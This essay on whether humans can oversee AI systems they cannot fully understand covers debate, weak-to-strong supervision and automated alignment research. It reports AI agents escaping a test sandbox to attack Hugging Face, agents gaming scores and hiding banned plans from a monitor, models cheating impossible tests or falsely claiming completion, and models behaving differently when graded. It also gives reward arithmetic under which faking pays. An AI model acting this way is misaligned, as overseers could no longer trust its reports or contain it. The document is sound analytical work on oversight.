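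To find out whether people can understand a mysterious feature of a network, researchers have to try to teach it to them, as they did with AlphaZero's chess concepts. A trial could use 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature. People would have to say which ones do, and guessing would get about 50 right. One group would receive the best available description of the feature, while another would receive no description but practise on thousands of labelled examples. Researchers would also train a small new network on the same examples to check whether there is a pattern to learn.

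If people with the description get 90 right, the concept is ordinary. If they get 55 but those who practised get 85, people can learn the concept even though nobody has found words for it yet. The interesting result would be both groups staying near 50 while the small network gets 95.

Even then, the obstacle might be the concept's size. David Weinberger's imagined arthritis pattern depends on 50 factors at once, more than anyone can keep in mind, although each is easy to understand. So the researchers should repeat the trial and let people track the conditions with notes and a computer. If their scores rose, the concept was only too big to keep in mind. If their scores didn't rise after years of attempts by good teachers with good tools, it would be reasonable to suspect that the network had found a distinction people can't grasp.

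## What happens to human oversight if understanding falls behind

A network may use concepts that nobody can grasp and still do its job well. The danger for oversight is that people who can't follow what a system does may also fail to notice when it goes wrong. Researchers who worry about this have roughly the following sequence in mind:

1. AI systems do work that people can't follow, because it is too fast, too long or too unfamiliar.
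2. People therefore judge the systems by their results.
3. Training rewards whatever looks good to the judge, including errors the judge can't see and successful attempts to mislead.
4. Errors and deception go unnoticed until they have done serious damage.

This can happen without anyone setting out to build a dishonest system. Suppose a model can work honestly, which means completing 60% of its hardest tasks and admitting failure on the rest. Or it can fake its results, which fools the judge 90% of the time. Training gives a reward of 1 for work the judge accepts and takes away 5 for a fake the judge catches. On average, the model earns:

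- for honest work: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- for faking: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

Training therefore favours honest work. But if a more capable model can fool the judge 98% of the time, faking earns 0.88 and training favours faking instead. The penalty is the same, but the judge now catches too few fakes for it to deter faking. The model's visible reasoning can reveal some fakes, though it is becoming less informative.

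### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto, which 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

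He argues mainly that current training methods produce models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

One of Christiano's main examples is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Christiano thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over. The incident is good evidence that agents will break rules together for the sake of a score, but those exceptions make it much weaker evidence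 that they would try to overthrow a government.

Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at something like 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he says any such number is a subjective opinion and hopes the real chance is much lower. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He also complains that companies hold the key evidence. Three METR researchers spent weeks studying private data at Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his about how fast AI is advancing, but they couldn't publish the results.

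In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to review AI. He says that the training method he helped to invent "will probably break down at some point".

### Losing control without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower way to lose control, in which no AI system rebels. It argues that economies and governments now serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the customer has earned money too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour.

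If AI does most of the work, most of the money now paid in wages will stop going to workers, and businesses will have less reason to make what workers want. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies will also have less reason to listen to its citizens. Something similar has happened in some countries that depend on oil revenue, although Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

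Competition also pushes firms to reduce oversight. Suppose a firm's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs five minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 104 people working eight-hour days, while a rival that reviews one in a hundred would need about one. Unless bad decisions cost more than the reviewers' wages, the careful firm will lose business or copy its rival.

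AI companies may feel this pressure early. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. One professor predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would do everything they could to remove people. But the team had invited 182 researchers, and those who accepted may have been more worried than the rest.

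Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice and stop the process, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture that might otherwise restrain them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption matters because workers would keep some bargaining power if progress stalled while some essential work still needed people.

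Dennett warned about machines with more authority than competence, but this argument applies even to machines that do their jobs very well. Understanding the machines wouldn't be enough to keep people in control, since voters could know exactly how an AI-run economy worked and still have little power to change it.

### When checking is easier than producing

The main hope for oversight is that people can check work they couldn't have done themselves. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 may take 24 divisions if we try each prime in turn. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication.

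This hope holds up well in several fields where machines have advanced most. Lean can check a proof that nobody has read, match results show how well a Go program plays, and a chemist can measure whether an enzyme works. Park wants to extend proof checking by requiring AI systems to put the claims behind important decisions into a form that independent software can check. Park admits that a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer a badly specified question.

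Checking an AI system's advice is much harder when the effects take a long time to appear. Someone who follows its pension advice may not know for thirty years whether it was good, and by then the developer will have trained many more models on customers' immediate reactions. People also tend to rate advice highly when it tells them what they hoped to hear. A company director can check the arithmetic in a proposed merger and still be unable to tell whether the merger is wise.

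Research direction is also difficult because when a laboratory chooses one project over another, nobody finds out what the rejected project would have produced. Experts can offer a judgment, but they often disagree, as they did in the TASTE experiment.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "crisp" if it has clear standards of success and "fuzzy" if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define what a bus looks like. The dangerous ones are those that people consistently misjudge. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and it took experiments, rather than the opinions of more physicists, to correct the mistake.

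### Debate between AI systems

One way to make checking easier is to have two AI systems argue for different answers while a person or a weaker model judges. The hope is that the honest side can show the judge exactly where the other side's argument fails.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has no time to add them up. Each debater gives a total for each half of the list. Because their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and the judge tells them to repeat the process on that half. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

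In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories. Two language models debated the answers and could read and quote from the text, while the judges couldn't read it. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without help and 88% after a debate. When weaker language models were the judges, their accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

These are large gains, but the judges didn't have the story, so debate may have helped mainly by giving them the relevant quotations. Helping a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning is harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with hearing from one adviser or seeing only the answer, in fields where researchers can verify the answers, and found that debate helps.

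A newer experiment was less encouraging about AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), but weaker AI judges had no comparable gain in most settings, and some got worse. The human result is also modest, since the judges were still wrong more than two times in five. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, but its results are not evidence of this. Accuracy on those topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, with p = 1.0.

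The difference between human and AI judges matters because training a model can take millions of judgments, far more than people could make. If debate works only with human judges, developers can use it for important decisions but not for most of the training.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

Another approach is to accept that the supervisor will be weaker than the model and make the best use of the supervisor's imperfect guidance. This can work because a strong model may already have most of the ability it needs, so the supervisor only has to show it which task to do. If the supervisor's mistakes are random, the model may learn the pattern behind the correct answers and ignore the mistakes. But if the supervisor always prefers longer answers, the model will probably learn to prefer them too.

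Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small language model as the teacher and one with about eight times as many parameters as the student. One task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The researchers measured success as:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

Here the best score is what the same student scores when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the best score is 80%, and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

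Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared what they found. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

That is a striking result for a small model and a narrow task. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another of their methods failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on a much larger Claude model with the company's training system, the score improved by only half a point, which could easily have been noise.

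The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One was to change a single answer and resubmit the whole set to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On the programming task, they ran the code to find out whether it worked, so they didn't need the teacher.

The researchers could calculate the score only because they had the correct answers and had kept them from the agents. With a system that knows more than any person, nobody would have those answers. Researchers could use a method that had worked in tests like this one, but they would have to trust that it still worked.

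Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect that to change if developers reward agents only for results, and they suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow.

### Agents that reduced ten alignment failures

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues was a broader test of AI agents as alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents worked on ten measurable failures, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

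Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it clearly made the small model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The score measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score 0%, although the ordinary average is 53%. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting one test.

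The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception. Across behaviors, their results ranged from 26% for agreeing with false beliefs to 96% for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. All ten methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* makes the difference look even larger by reporting that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and human researchers 20%. The 20% seems to be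 an average, because the best human idea closed at least half of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Having a less capable model improve a more capable one is closer to what developers would need if each generation of AI had to help align the next.

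A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise a banned plan. The monitor relied on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, so it could have missed tricks that the model doesn't recognise as cheating. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) warns that in science generally, a check by a system with the same training and blind spots is an "echo" of the original work and not an independent test.

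### Failures that nobody can score

A later version of the August paper has a more cautious title without the word "reliably", *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The agents needed a score that they could try to improve, and there is no score for a failure that nobody has noticed. Some failures may also appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so agents couldn't test hundreds of solutions to them in a weekend.

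Bowkis and colleagues think the most important question in alignment is whether a developer's next model is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Developers can't safely find out by giving the model the power to do serious harm and waiting, so they have to infer the answer from tests, experiments on weaker models and studies of the model's internals.

If AI agents do that research and people approve it, training will tend to remove the mistakes people notice and leave the ones they miss. There is already evidence of models misrepresenting work they couldn't do. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. People can catch many such cases today because they know the tasks are impossible.

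Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But suppose all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave. If that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and every study would miss the model if it were, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Debate doesn't solve this, because there is no single fact the debaters can look up to settle how closely the studies' errors are related.

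Joe Carlsmith makes a more hopeful case in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Agents that are good at measurable experiments could do a lot of oversight research, such as testing debate and finding better ways to detect scheming. Researchers could test whether these methods help beginners with questions that experts can answer and beginners can't. That would be progress, but someone would still have to judge whether a method that helps beginners supervise experts would also help experts supervise far more capable AI.

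### Aircraft, drugs and markets

Sceptics point out that people already oversee many things that no single person understands. No engineer knows every part of an airliner, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked, and nobody can follow every trade on a stock exchange. Regulators instead require tests before use, make companies pay for harm, and set limits, such as selling dangerous drugs only by prescription or pausing trading when prices fall too fast.

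Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who expects AI alignment to work like aviation safety. No grand theory explains why planes crash. If metal fatigue causes a crash, regulators require engine inspections, and they also look for new problems before anyone dies. Decker thinks people will fix AI's faults one at a time too, and he doubts that they can learn much about a system before it exists.

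This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks people must fully understand a machine before they can use it safely. But an engine part behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. If an AI system can distinguish a test from real use, even a long run of good test results may be weak evidence of what it will do afterwards.

In his reply to Decker, Scott Alexander imagines a man enslaved by demons who are no cleverer than he is and so slow that they need hours to do what he does in a minute. They beat him for mistakes and attempts to escape, so he learns to flatter them and hand in passable work. They can learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do if he were strong enough to leave.

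Some evidence suggests that training can make a model behave differently when it expects a grade. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst tests it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. When a prompt said that the model would be graded and the grader was clearly visible, it could be induced to do things it otherwise refused. The model behaved worse under observation, which is the reverse of what Alexander fears, but its behaviour in tests was still a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

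People have some experience with products that adapt to tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Tax inspectors and auditors use surprise visits, independent records and rewards for informers to catch people who try to deceive them. These checks are better models for overseeing AI than aircraft inspection is, but they work partly because the inspectors are about as capable as the people they inspect.

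Liability, which Dennett favoured, is less useful if the harm is too large for any company to pay for. Limits on use may be the most valuable of the three, because a system without access to a bank account can't empty it, whatever its goals. Such limits can fail, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, when the agents got out of an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI then changed how it tests and contains its agents, much as Decker would expect. Such changes are possible as long as people are still in control after the failure.
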